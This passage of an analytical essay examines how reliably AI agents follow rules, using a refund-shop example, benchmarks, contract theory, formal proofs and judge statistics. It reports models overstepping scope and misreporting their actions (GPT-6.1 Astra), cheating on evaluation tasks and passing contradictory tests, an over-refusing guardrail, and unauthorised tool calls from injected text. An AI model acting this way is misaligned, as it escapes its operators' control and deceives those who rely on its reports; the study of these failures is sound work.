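Here the plain checklist worked best for Qwen3-235B, scoring 0.77 on a scale that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. The transcript scored 0.67, the agent's own list 0.71 and the gate 0.70. With the smaller model, the gate scored 0.55, below the transcript's 0.63. It refused about 22 choices per run, of which about 17 were correct. Directives had a related problem with Qwen3-235B. The matcher's announcements were right only 72 per cent of the time, and the agent followed the wrong ones too. All the runs used the same simulated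 week, so the exact figures may not carry over to another, but an agent that obeys its instructions will also repeat the errors in them.

R1 is like the airline rules, because a record can show whether an approval exists. R3 is closer to PM-Bench. If the shop blocked every message a model judged untrue, it would also block some true ones, and customers would wait while the assistant tried other wordings until one passed.

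### Copying a token before it expires

Some rules leave no room for interpretation and still cause trouble. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, tested whether agents respect the conditions attached to things their tools give them. A download link may expire after a few minutes, for example, and it may stop working if the agent changes a single character. Such a condition is a "contract" in a narrow sense:

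$$C = (o, t_{\text{issue}}, \tau, \pi)$$

The tool issues the item $o$ at time $t_{\text{issue}}$ with a lifetime $\tau$, and $\pi$ is a test of whether a copy is intact. If the agent submits a copy $o'$ at time $t'$, it complies only if

$$t_{\text{issue}} \le t' < t_{\text{issue}} + \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \pi(o') = 1.$$

The refund assistant would face this if each approval came with a code valid for ten minutes. It could recall R1 exactly and still mistype the code or use it too late.

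Wang and colleagues ran 38 model variants on 33 tasks, three times each. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8 per cent of runs. OpenAI has since released successors to GPT-5.2, its newest model in the test, so current models may do better, but the comparison between versions is likely to stay useful for longer. GPT-5 succeeded in about 71 per cent of runs, GPT-5.1 in 48 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 75 per cent. Wang and colleagues believe all three share the same original model, so they attribute the dip to later training. Most of the added failures were in copying items exactly. A shop that had tested its assistant on GPT-5 would have learned little about how well the same instructions would work after the upgrade.

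The paper also tests whether it helps to tell a model what went wrong. GPT-5.1 repeated 42 runs that it had failed. It succeeded in 6 when it tried again without feedback, in 8 when given a correct description of its error, and in 5 when given an incorrect one. The paper calls the descriptions an actionable signal, but correct feedback produced three more successes than incorrect feedback, and the model still failed 34 of the 42 runs after being told its mistake.

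### Many rules at once

A real set of instructions contains far more than three rules. Zhang and colleagues cite studies from 2024 to 2026 as evidence that compliance falls as standing instructions accumulate, but note that none of them isolates how the agent's record of its task produces the decline. In their own experiment, they varied the number of steps in the project from 5 to 18 while keeping the conversation at 44 turns, and the transcript score stayed between 0.34 and 0.50 without a steady decline. Project steps are different from rules, but the result suggests that the amount to remember isn't the whole explanation.

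Even with no decay at all, the chance of keeping every rule shrinks as the rules multiply. Suppose the assistant follows each of $n$ rules with probability $p$, independently of the others. It follows all of them with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and 20 rules that matter in a session,

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

so almost one session in five contains a breach. If $p$ itself falls as the shop adds rules, a new rule makes the old ones less reliable too. This is a good reason to move rules such as R1 out of the instructions and into code where possible, and to leave the instructions for what code can't check.

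### GPT-6.1 Astra

More capable models don't necessarily stay within their instructions more reliably. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help but worse in two respects. It would continue without asking the user for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe, and it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. OpenAI calls the first problem one of "scope authorization". In the refund shop, the equivalent would be paying without approval and then giving a false account of it, which bears on both R1 and R3.

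Outsiders can't easily assess a developer's internal tests, but the UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, in simulated security tests, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. Still, the finding matters for anyone hoping to fix a breach by rewording the rule, because clearer wording does much less for a model that has understood a limit and found a reason to exceed it than for one that has misunderstood.

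### No rule covers every case

Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what the parties should do in some circumstances, as almost every contract does. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes time. They may also care about things that neither could prove to a court, such as whether a clerk made an effort to help a difficult customer.

Suppose the supervisor approved a refund and the customer then asked for a replacement instead. Under R2, the assistant must still pay. The shop can add an exception for replacements, but in the next case the supervisor may have clicked on the wrong order. A human clerk would handle both cases without an exception, because the clerk knows what refunds are for.

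Formal rules have the same gap. When Zhang and colleagues connected their smaller model to working tools, it sometimes responded to a request for a blocked step by carrying out the missing prerequisites unasked and then the step. The gate allowed each call because the calls came in the right order. The brief also included an instruction to act only on request, but the gate did not enforce it. With a stricter gate that refused unrequested steps, success was 0.96 rather than 0.88, but with 50 episodes per version the difference could be due to chance.

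In software engineering, *design by contract* means specifying the conditions that must hold before a component runs and the conditions it guarantees afterwards. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) applies this to language models by wrapping each call in such conditions. If the output fails, the layer sends the model the error message and has it try again, up to a limit. If the output still fails, the surrounding code can return a safe default or pass on the raw output. The contract is therefore a target with a measurable success rate, which is weaker than a guarantee in the traditional sense.

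Leoveanu-Condrei also observes that two agents that satisfy the same contracts are equivalent with respect to those contracts. But two refund assistants could satisfy every written condition even if one patiently finds out what went wrong and the other rejects any claim it can find a true reason to reject. Both comply because R3 only requires that the reason be true. Stricter conditions would narrow the difference, but Leoveanu-Condrei warns that conditions that are too strict make an agent brittle and rule out good solutions along with bad ones.

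### Rewarding one task out of two

A gap in the rules does more harm when somebody rewards what the rules measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one of its examples, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect to encourage pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

A small version of their model fits the refund desk. Suppose a human clerk divides a day's effort between closing cases, $a$, and making sure that the reasons given to customers are true, $b$. The shop can count closed cases but can't observe $b$. The clerk likes to be moderately busy and will happily supply two units of effort for a fixed wage $s$, but dislikes doing more or less than that. If the shop adds a bonus $p$ for each unit of $a$, the clerk's satisfaction is

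$$u(a,b) = s + p\,a - \tfrac{1}{2}(a + b - 2)^2.$$

The shop needs both tasks done, since a case closed with a false reason leads to a complaint. Let the day's work be worth $100\,ab$ euros to the shop.

With no bonus, the clerk supplies $a + b = 2$ and doesn't mind how to divide it. The shop can ask for an equal split and get $a = b = 1$, which is worth 100 euros. Now let the bonus be $p = 1$. An extra unit of effort on closing cases earns money, and the same effort on checking reasons earns nothing. The clerk drops the checking entirely, so $b = 0$, and increases $a$ until the added strain cancels the bonus:

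$$a - 2 = p, \qquad \text{so } a = 3.$$

The clerk puts three times as much effort into closing cases, and the day's work is worth nothing to the shop. A tiny bonus would have done the same damage, because any reward ends the clerk's indifference. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be best even if the employer can measure one of the tasks well.

The result is extreme because the two tasks compete for the same effort and the clerk has no preference between them. If checking reasons took no effort away from closing cases, the bonus would be harmless. If the clerk took some pride in honesty, $b$ would fall, but not to zero. Milder versions still give a result in the same direction, as long as the tasks compete.

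### From clerks to AI systems

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this branch of economics to AI. A developer who trains a system by rewarding it is in the employer's position, because the reward leaves out much of what the developer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts between people work despite their gaps because law, custom and shared norms fill them in. A removal worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention it, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock it over. They therefore want AI systems that can draw on the same outside norms when the stated objective doesn't cover a situation.

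This is persuasive about why even a better list of rules will never be complete, but the analogy with employment is weaker elsewhere. A clerk has their own preferences, and a bonus competes with them. Replacing the bonus with a fixed wage restores the clerk's ordinary conscientiousness. That remedy has no direct counterpart for the refund assistant, which receives no rewards during a session. Rewards act on the model during training, where they shape the dispositions it later brings to the shop. If a developer removed every reward, the model would not be trained to follow instructions. In the ContractBench results, models without instruction training scored at or near zero.

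Language models have also changed one part of the problem since 2018, because they are trained on a vast amount of text about how people behave and can usually explain why one should walk around the vase. The tests of GPT-6 Astra showed that a model can still recognise what is expected and not do it. An agent that can state the implied term and then ignore it needs something other than better knowledge of norms.

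OpenAI's trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra probably has a different mechanism from the two-task problem, although it looks similar. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in a report that Mint carried, that developers have to find the right line between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a task meets friction. The clerk neglected one task because the other used up the effort. An agent that pushes ahead without permission does so because the same persistence that helps it finish difficult tasks also keeps it going when it should have asked. Measuring scope as well as completion lets a developer notice the problem, as OpenAI did, but the developer still has to find a training method that improves one without worsening the other.

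### Passing the test without doing the task

Programming is the easiest place to study agents that pass a check without doing what it is meant to verify, because the usual check is a set of automated tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written description. An agent that follows the description must fail, so every pass is evidence that it put the tests above the task. Leading models often passed, and the rate depended considerably on the wording of the instructions and on how much access the agent had to the tests. The method has the advantage of not requiring any judgement about the agent's motives. However, it creates an unusual situation in which honest work can't succeed, so an operator can't tell from its rates how often agents do the same thing when the task is possible.

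Evidence from ordinary tasks came in June 2026, when METR (2026), a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR normally summarises a model's ability as its *50% time horizon*. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not the time that the model can run on its own. The tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate then depended mainly on what it did with those runs:

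| How METR counts a run with detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| As a failure, which is its normal rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. R&D World gives a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle estimate and quotes METR's view that none of the three is a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

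Counting cheating as failure is the right rule for measuring how often the model does the task as intended. But the resulting score isn't a safe lower limit on ability, because METR can only count the cheating it detects, and undetected cheating raises the score. The score can understate ability too, since a model that cheats on a task it could have done honestly is marked as failing. METR also groups rule-breaking with the use of loopholes, so its figures can't separate runs where the model disobeyed instructions from runs where it followed them but missed their purpose.

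The refund shop would face the same choice in its monthly figures. Suppose the assistant closes 900 of 1,000 sessions, and the shop finds that 200 of those 900 ended with a false reason. The completion rate is 90 per cent if the shop counts those 200 as successes, 70 per cent if it counts them as failures and 87.5 per cent if it leaves them out. A manager who rewarded the team behind the assistant for the 90 per cent figure would create the same incentive as the clerk's bonus. The shop can calculate the other two figures only if it can detect the false reasons.

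## What can checking an output prove?

How much a check can detect depends on the rule. For some tasks, the shop doesn't have to trust the producer. Suppose it asks an agent to sort a list of order numbers. The answer is right if each number is at least as large as the one before it and every number occurs as often in the answer as in the original list. A short program can test both conditions, and the test is equally reliable no matter who or what did the sorting.

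Leaving out either condition ruins the check. An empty list is in perfect order, and the unsorted original contains all the right numbers. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output, $\varphi$ for the requirement and $V$ for the check. The check is *complete* if

$$V(x,y) = 1 \iff \varphi(x,y),$$

so that it passes every correct output and stops every incorrect one.

R2 allows a check of this kind. Before the session closes, the program compares the list of approved refunds with the list of payments and confirms that each approval matches exactly one payment, for the same order and amount. This proves only that the two lists match. If the bank rejects a transfer that the list shows as paid, R2 appears satisfied even though the customer has not received the refund. The check also misses anything else the agent did, just as checking that order numbers are sorted would not reveal that the agent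 had sent them to a stranger.

### Certificates

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. The factor 83 is a *certificate* that 8,051 is not prime, meaning extra information that lets a sceptic confirm a claim without repeating the search. With $c$ for the certificate,

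$$V(x,y,c) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi(x,y).$$

The implication runs only one way. If nobody supplies a factor, the number may be prime, or nobody may have looked hard enough.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applies this idea to programs from strangers. A computer receives a program that it would like to run at full speed, without watching every instruction. The procedure goes like this:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may write only to its own part of the memory.
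2. The producer sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software works through the program and computes a logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A proof checker confirms that the supplied proof really proves this formula. Only then does the computer run the program.

Suppose the program fills a table with places numbered 0 to 99, and writes to place $2i$ for each $i$ from 0 to 49. The verification condition is

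$$0 \le i \le 49 \;\Rightarrow\; 0 \le 2i \le 99,$$

which is easy to prove. If somebody changes the program so that it writes to place $3i$, the condition changes with it and becomes false at $i = 34$, so no valid proof exists. The recipient doesn't need to know who made the change or why. It still has to trust its own proof checker, the software that computes the condition, and the logical rules that both use. These are small enough to inspect, and they stay the same for every producer.

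However, the proof shows only that the program follows the policy. A program that fills the table with zeros instead of the right numbers would also pass.

A supervisor's digital signature on each approval can serve as a simpler certificate for R1. The payment service can verify the signature itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the assistant's account of the approval, even if the approval passes through the assistant. The signature has to cover the order number, the amount and a serial number that the service accepts only once, or an old approval could release a new payment. A valid signature proves that somebody with the supervisor's key approved this refund, but not that the customer deserved it.

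### 722 mathematical manuscripts

Any trained reader is supposed to be able to check a mathematical proof, but this is difficult when the proof is long. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how referees at a leading journal spent years reviewing Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and still could not certify all of it. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it. Mathematicians now often use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof.

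On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them the work of an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean.

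OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised another 14. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. A proof checker would typically catch a wrong sign, because the next step no longer follows from the one before.

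A missing certificate doesn't make a result false. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Without formal proofs, readers have to check the manuscripts themselves, which could take a long time because there are hundreds of them and experts have found some barely readable.

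Producing a formal proof doesn't always take prohibitively long. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

That solution also shows how a valid certificate can mislead. OpenAI released a paper along with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and finds that they don't match. In many places, the Lean code imposes stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, nevertheless thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according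 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

If Hansen is right, the code verifies the theorem but not the written proof. To trust the theorem, a mathematician has to read its final formal statement, check the definitions it uses, and make sure the proof adds no assumptions. Strange intermediate steps don't make the theorem less trustworthy. But if the code proves a different lemma from the one in the paper, it gives no assurance to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma.

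### Well-formed and false

In Lean, a theorem is a type, which is a description of what a piece of data must be like, and a proof is a piece of data of that type. Leoveanu-Condrei applies the same correspondence to language models and suggests that an output that satisfies a contract can count as a proof of the contract's specification. This is right, but such an output proves only what the type can express. A type in Lean can require a list to be the sorted form of another list, whereas the types that agent programs normally use describe little more than the structure of the data.

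A *schema* is such a description for a record. Suppose a customer returned a faulty kettle on time and the assistant produces this record when it declines the refund:

| Field | Value | Schema requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order | 48213 | A whole number |
| Decision | declined | "paid" or "declined" |
| Amount | 0.00 | A number with two decimals, not below zero |
| Reason | The parcel came back after the return window | Text of 10 to 300 characters |

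The record satisfies the schema but violates R3. A schema check fully verifies an output's form. This is useful because a program that expects a number may crash or pay the wrong sum if it gets a sentence instead. Some programs guarantee the form by allowing only text that still fits the schema at each step of the model's reply. Every reply then passes, so passing is no longer evidence of a careful reply.

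Repairing a record can make it worse. The retries in Leoveanu-Condrei's layer can have the model correct or fill in fields until each contains valid data. This is reasonable for a misspelt date. But if the assistant leaves the reason blank because it doesn't know why the refund failed, a repair that requires 10 characters replaces the blank with an invented reason.

The shop can make part of R3 fully checkable by replacing free text with a list of reasons, each tied to a test. "Late return" passes only if the recorded return date is later than the deadline. The list needs an option for cases that fit none of the reasons, preferably one that sends the case to a person. Otherwise the assistant has to pick the closest reason, even if it is false.

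Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, take a similar approach with an assistant that briefs investors on 25 Korean companies. The surrounding program decides which statements may enter an answer and ties each to a source document, and the model phrases them. When Ahn and Kim relied on prompts alone, some answers that reached the reader contained forbidden investment recommendations or internal processing details. The program's checks blocked all of these without making any of 120 answers less useful. A separate guardrail also stopped the violations, but it refused so often that only 88 of the 120 answers remained useful. Ahn and Kim broke the rules on purpose to confirm that their validators would notice, a sensible precaution for any check that rarely finds a violation. Even with this design, the model can change the meaning of a true statement when rephrasing it, and no schema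 will catch that.

### Tests that reject correct answers

When an agent's output is itself a program, the usual check is to run it on examples. Suppose an agent writes a function that decides whether a refund needs approval, and the shop tests it with 50, 150 and 350 euros. A function that sets the limit at 300 euros passes all three tests. Adding tests at 200 and 200.01 euros would expose this mistake, but the function might still fail on an order in another currency. Tests sample a program's behaviour, so a pass proves only that the program gave the expected answers on those inputs. (An agent may also aim at the tests instead of the task, as ImpossibleBench showed.)

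The expected answers can also be wrong. R1 requires approval only *above* 200 euros. If the test writer misremembers this and expects an approval request at exactly 200, the test rejects every correct function and passes an incorrect one.

Such mistakes are common even in widely used tests. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. An agent reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and a set of tests checks whether the change works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, which it had chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these, or 59.4 per cent, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That percentage can't be applied to the other 362 problems, which models failed less often, but the 82 flawed problems are at least 16 per cent of the whole collection. OpenAI's audit of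 SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of the same kind, found that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training. This makes flawed tests more harmful, because a model that has memorized the original fix could pass a test that wrongly requires some detail of that fix, while a model that produces a different correct fix fails.

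When a test fails, either the program or the test may be wrong. A team that automatically blocks an agent's work whenever a test fails will sometimes block correct work, and an agent told to make every test pass may have to write an incorrect program to do so.

### Why no program can check every program

Tests can only sample behaviour, and the shop cannot replace them with a tool that reads any program and decides whether it will ever break R1. *Rice's theorem*, which the American mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, rules out this tool and many others like it.

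Let $f_p$ be the function that a program $p$ computes, with no value on inputs for which $p$ runs forever. A property of behaviour is a set $S$ of such functions. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that for a non-trivial $S$ there is no program $D$ that always finishes and satisfies

$$D(p) = 1 \iff f_p \in S \quad \text{for every program } p.$$

The proof uses an older result of Alan Turing's, that no program can decide for every program $M$ and input $w$ whether $M$ eventually halts on $w$. Take the property "breaks R1 on some input", and count the payments that a program requests as part of its output. Suppose a program $D$ could decide this property. For any $M$ and $w$, one could then build a new program $N$ with two steps:

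1. Run $M$ on $w$, cut off from the payment tool, and throw away the result.
2. Request an unapproved payment of 350 euros.

If $M$ halts on $w$, then $N$ goes on to the second step and breaks R1. If $M$ runs forever, $N$ never gets there and complies. $D$'s answer about $N$ would therefore reveal whether $M$ halts, and Turing showed that no program can decide this in every case. The general proof is the same, with any program that has the property in the second step. (If the program that runs forever already has the property, one applies the argument to the opposite property.)

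The theorem rules out only a checker that always finishes, is always right and works on every program, so the shop still has several options. The theorem doesn't affect checks on a finished output, such as the sorted list. The shop can also make agents write refund rules in a restricted language without loops, in which every program has a limited number of paths that a checker can go through one by one. Or it can ask a narrower question, such as whether the program breaks R1 on a given input within 10,000 steps. The checker can answer that by running the program for that many steps and seeing whether it breaks R1.

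The shop can also demand a proof of compliance, as Necula's recipient does, and reject any program that comes without one. This excludes some programs that comply with R1, because no sound proof system has a proof for every such program. If one did, the shop could decide whether any program complies by searching at the same time for a proof of compliance and for a run that breaks the rule. One of the searches would always succeed, but Rice's theorem rules out such a general method. In practice, the producer can usually choose a program that is easy to prove compliant, and has a reason to do so when the shop requires a proof.

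Rice's theorem is a poor argument against verifying a language model itself. A model that reads at most 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program could in principle check them all. There are about $10^{4699}$ of them, which makes the task impractical but not undecidable. Researchers might avoid checking each input separately by finding a proof that covers many at once.

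### Checks in 40 agent systems

Weng and colleagues investigated what programs actually check when they rely on a model. They surveyed 496 places where this happens, known as *call sites*, in 40 popular open-source agent systems. Of the outputs at these sites, 48 per cent help determine what the program does next or run as code. Nearly three quarters of those take effect without any person seeing them.

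Code contains the checks that somebody wrote but no trace of the ones that nobody thought of. Weng and colleagues therefore needed a standard that didn't come from the checks already in the code. They divided the work among four AI agents, all using the model GPT-5.6 Sol and each with access to different material:

1. The specification agent read the call site and described what it had to achieve, leaving out how the code achieved it.
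2. The derivation agent saw only this description. From it, the agent derived an *expected contract*, which lists the conditions that should hold before the call, in the request and after the reply.
3. The extraction agent saw only the code and listed the conditions that the program enforced, the *implemented contract*.
4. The comparison agent received the description and both contracts, and judged whether the program satisfied each expected condition.

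The derivation agent could include a condition only if it could name a failure that would otherwise be possible. The condition also had to allow every legitimate output and require something that the other conditions didn't already imply.

Counting checks overstates how well the systems are protected. Code checked both before and after the call at 82 per cent of sites, but only 5.3 per cent of sites satisfied their whole contract, and the programs left 63 per cent of the expected conditions unmet. In most cases the program had a check that covered only some values or some paths through the code. It had no corresponding check for 15 per cent of the conditions. Conditions on the model's reply were unmet most often, at 72 per cent.

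Weng and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difference between form and meaning. Programs check whether a reply has the right format but often don't check whether the action it proposes was one of those on offer. In JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, the model chose a tool outside the permitted selection in all five test runs, with no attacker involved. But programs also omit easy checks on form. In 27 of the systems, they found 268 formal conditions, such as the maximum length of a list, that appeared only in the prompt, although a little code could have enforced them.

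The 5.3 per cent figure partly follows from the 63 per cent figure. The chances multiply, as with the shop's list of rules, so a site with a 37 per cent chance of meeting each of four independent conditions has only about a 2 per cent chance of meeting all four. When most conditions go unmet, a share of perfect sites roughly this low is to be expected. The low share does show that the gaps aren't confined to a few careless projects, and all 40 systems had some.

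Weng and colleagues examined 1,697 gaps and excluded 83 per cent because they posed no threat of the kind the researchers were looking for. For instance, a later check stopped the bad value or nothing used it. In 114 of the remaining cases, the missing condition would have broken or narrowed the path to harm. These 114 gaps amounted to 60 distinct faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of those faults in running systems.

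They then wrote a small patch for each of the 38 that enforced the missing condition in code. Every patch stopped the original failure, and 23 closed the fault completely. The other 15 left it partly open, some because the condition required a judgement about meaning that a fixed pattern couldn't make. The experiments used a single substitute model and up to ten phrasings of each request, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often. In 15 of the 22 cases that did not trigger, the model or the service that ran it declined to produce the harmful value. An operator would lose that protection by switching to a model that produced it.

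In their screening, Weng and colleagues also excluded gaps whose only effect was a failed run or poorer quality, with no unauthorised action, injected content or loss of service. This matters to the refund shop because a gap that lets the assistant close the session without paying an approved refund would probably be excluded, although the missed payment breaks R2. The 38 failures are therefore mostly evidence about things agents should not do, and much less about things they fail to do.

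### A contract that a model wrote

The finding that 63 per cent of conditions go unmet depends on the expected contracts being right, and a model wrote them. Weng and colleagues checked them carefully. Two of them reviewed every expected condition without seeing the code, and a third settled their disagreements. The two reviewers' agreement scored 0.95 on a statistic that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.60 on the better-known Cohen's kappa. Weng and colleagues fairly point out that kappa can be low despite near-perfect agreement when almost all items receive the same verdict, as they did here.

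Still, the reviewers were judging a draft, and two people who agree that a proposed condition is reasonable could write quite different contracts from scratch. A more demanding test would have several people derive contracts separately and count how many conditions they share. Weng and colleagues concede that other analysts might include slightly different conditions. They also note that 15 per cent of the expected conditions have no counterpart in the code, which shows that the contracts weren't simply copied from it, but not that they are correct.

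The 38 patches are better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the contract. In each case the program lacked an expected condition, a failure occurred, and enforcing the condition prevented the failure. But the patches involve only 68 of the 1,697 gaps. A model can also derive conditions that are too strict, as it did with the airline policy.

The specification agent learns what a call site is for from the program itself, and no amount of review removes this limitation. If the shop's 200-euro limit exists only in a staff handbook, no agent can derive it from the code, and the refund assistant could satisfy its whole expected contract while breaking R1 every day. A model could well propose a condition the shop forgot to write down, such as refunding an order only to the customer who placed it. It might also propose that no order should receive two refunds, which sounds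 just as sensible but is wrong if customers can return items from the same order on different days. The shop has to decide which of these conditions it wants before the program enforces them.

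## How much assurance do a fallible judge and a clean test record give?

The shop most needs a judge for R3, because no program can decide exactly whether damage "is consistent with normal wear". The shop can give a second language model the customer's photographs, the conversation and the order record, and have it estimate whether the assistant's reason is true. This judge will make two kinds of mistake, measured by its *miss rate*, the share of violations it lets through, and its *false-block rate*, the share of compliant outputs it stops.

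Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 messages, 100 of which give a false reason, and the judge has a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-block rate of 5 per cent.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False reason | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| True reason | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All messages | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 blocked messages, about 15 per cent, break the rule. About 0.1 per cent of the messages that reach customers break it, compared with 1 per cent without the judge, so the judge is useful even though most of its blocks are wrong. The 15 per cent and 0.1 per cent figures both depend on how common violations are. If the assistant improved until only 10 messages in 10,000 were false, the same judge would catch 9 of them and still block about 500 true ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of its blocks would then be right, and a clerk who reviewed them might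 soon start approving them without reading them.

The shop can't learn the miss rate from its daily records. Reviewing blocked messages reveals false blocks but no misses. To find misses, somebody has to read messages that passed, in this example more than 900 for each false reason found. Complaints also reveal some misses, but only those the customer noticed.

### The trade-off between the two errors

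Most judges produce a score, and the gate blocks every message that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and adds false blocks. A cleverer rule can sometimes reduce both, but only up to a limit. Suppose a simple judge can do no more than sort messages into three groups:

| What the judge finds | Share of false reasons | Share of true reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The record contradicts the reason | 60% | 3% |
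| The record doesn't settle it | 30% | 17% |
| The record supports the reason | 10% | 80% |

If the gate blocks only the first group, it misses 40 per cent of false reasons and blocks 3 per cent of true ones. Blocking the second group as well cuts misses to 10 per cent but raises false blocks to 20 per cent. Blocking a random half of the second group gives rates halfway between these, with 25 per cent misses and 11.5 per cent false blocks.

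No other rule does better with these three groups. Catching one more percentage point of the false reasons costs 0.05 points of the true ones in the first group, 0.57 in the second and 8 in the third. The cheapest way to reach any target is therefore to use up the first group before touching the second, and the second before the third. In general, the best rule blocks messages in order of the *likelihood ratio*,

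$$\Lambda(i) = \frac{P(i \mid \text{violation})}{P(i \mid \text{compliant})},$$

where $i$ is the information available about a message. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies it to gates for agents. For a given body of information, the lemma fixes the lowest false-block rate possible at each miss rate, and no rule, ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can get below this frontier. A wrapper can only change how often the gate blocks each group, and the likelihood ratio already gives the best order.

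The frontier depends on what "the same information" includes. If it includes only one judge's score, a second judge's score is new information and may help the gate. If it includes everything in the message and the order record, the frontier limits all judges that use only those sources, however many there are. Real judges probably fall well short of that second frontier, so a better prompt or model can still improve them. To move the frontier itself, the shop has to supply new information, such as the courier's delivery photograph.

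Extra information also helps only if the judge uses it. Ray showed each of 123 tool calls to a judge twice, changing only whether the instruction behind it came from the user, who had authority to give it, or from untrusted text that a tool had returned. A judge that saw only the call would do no better than chance, because the two calls were identical. With the context included, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier 97 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A model with 3 billion parameters did so 56 per cent of the time, and one with half a billion gave both versions the same score every time.

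### A bound on the miss rate

The frontier tells the shop what is possible but not which threshold will keep misses below, say, 1 per cent. For that, Ray uses *conformal risk control*, a statistical method that turns a set of known violations into a threshold with a guarantee:

1. The shop collects $n$ messages that it knows to be false, and the judge scores each one.
2. The shop chooses the miss rate $\delta$ that it will tolerate and calculates $k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta \rfloor$, which means $(n+1)\,\delta$ rounded down to a whole number.
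3. The gate blocks every message that scores at least as high as the $k$-th lowest of the $n$ scores. If $k$ is 0, it blocks everything.

The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*. The next false message must be like the $n$ known ones in the sense that every ordering of the $n+1$ messages is equally probable. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and the gate misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest $k$:

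$$P(\text{miss}) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \delta.$$

The proven bound holds even if the judge is poor, but the gate must then block far more true messages to achieve it.

To guarantee a miss rate of at most 1 per cent without blocking every message, the rule needs at least 99 known violations, because $(n+1) \times 0.01$ is below 1 for any smaller $n$. With 98, the strictest threshold short of blocking everything guarantees only a miss rate of at most 1 in 99, which is slightly too high, so the rule blocks every message. This satisfies the bound, but no customer gets a reply. If only 1 per cent of messages are false, somebody has to read about 9,900 of them to collect 99 violations.

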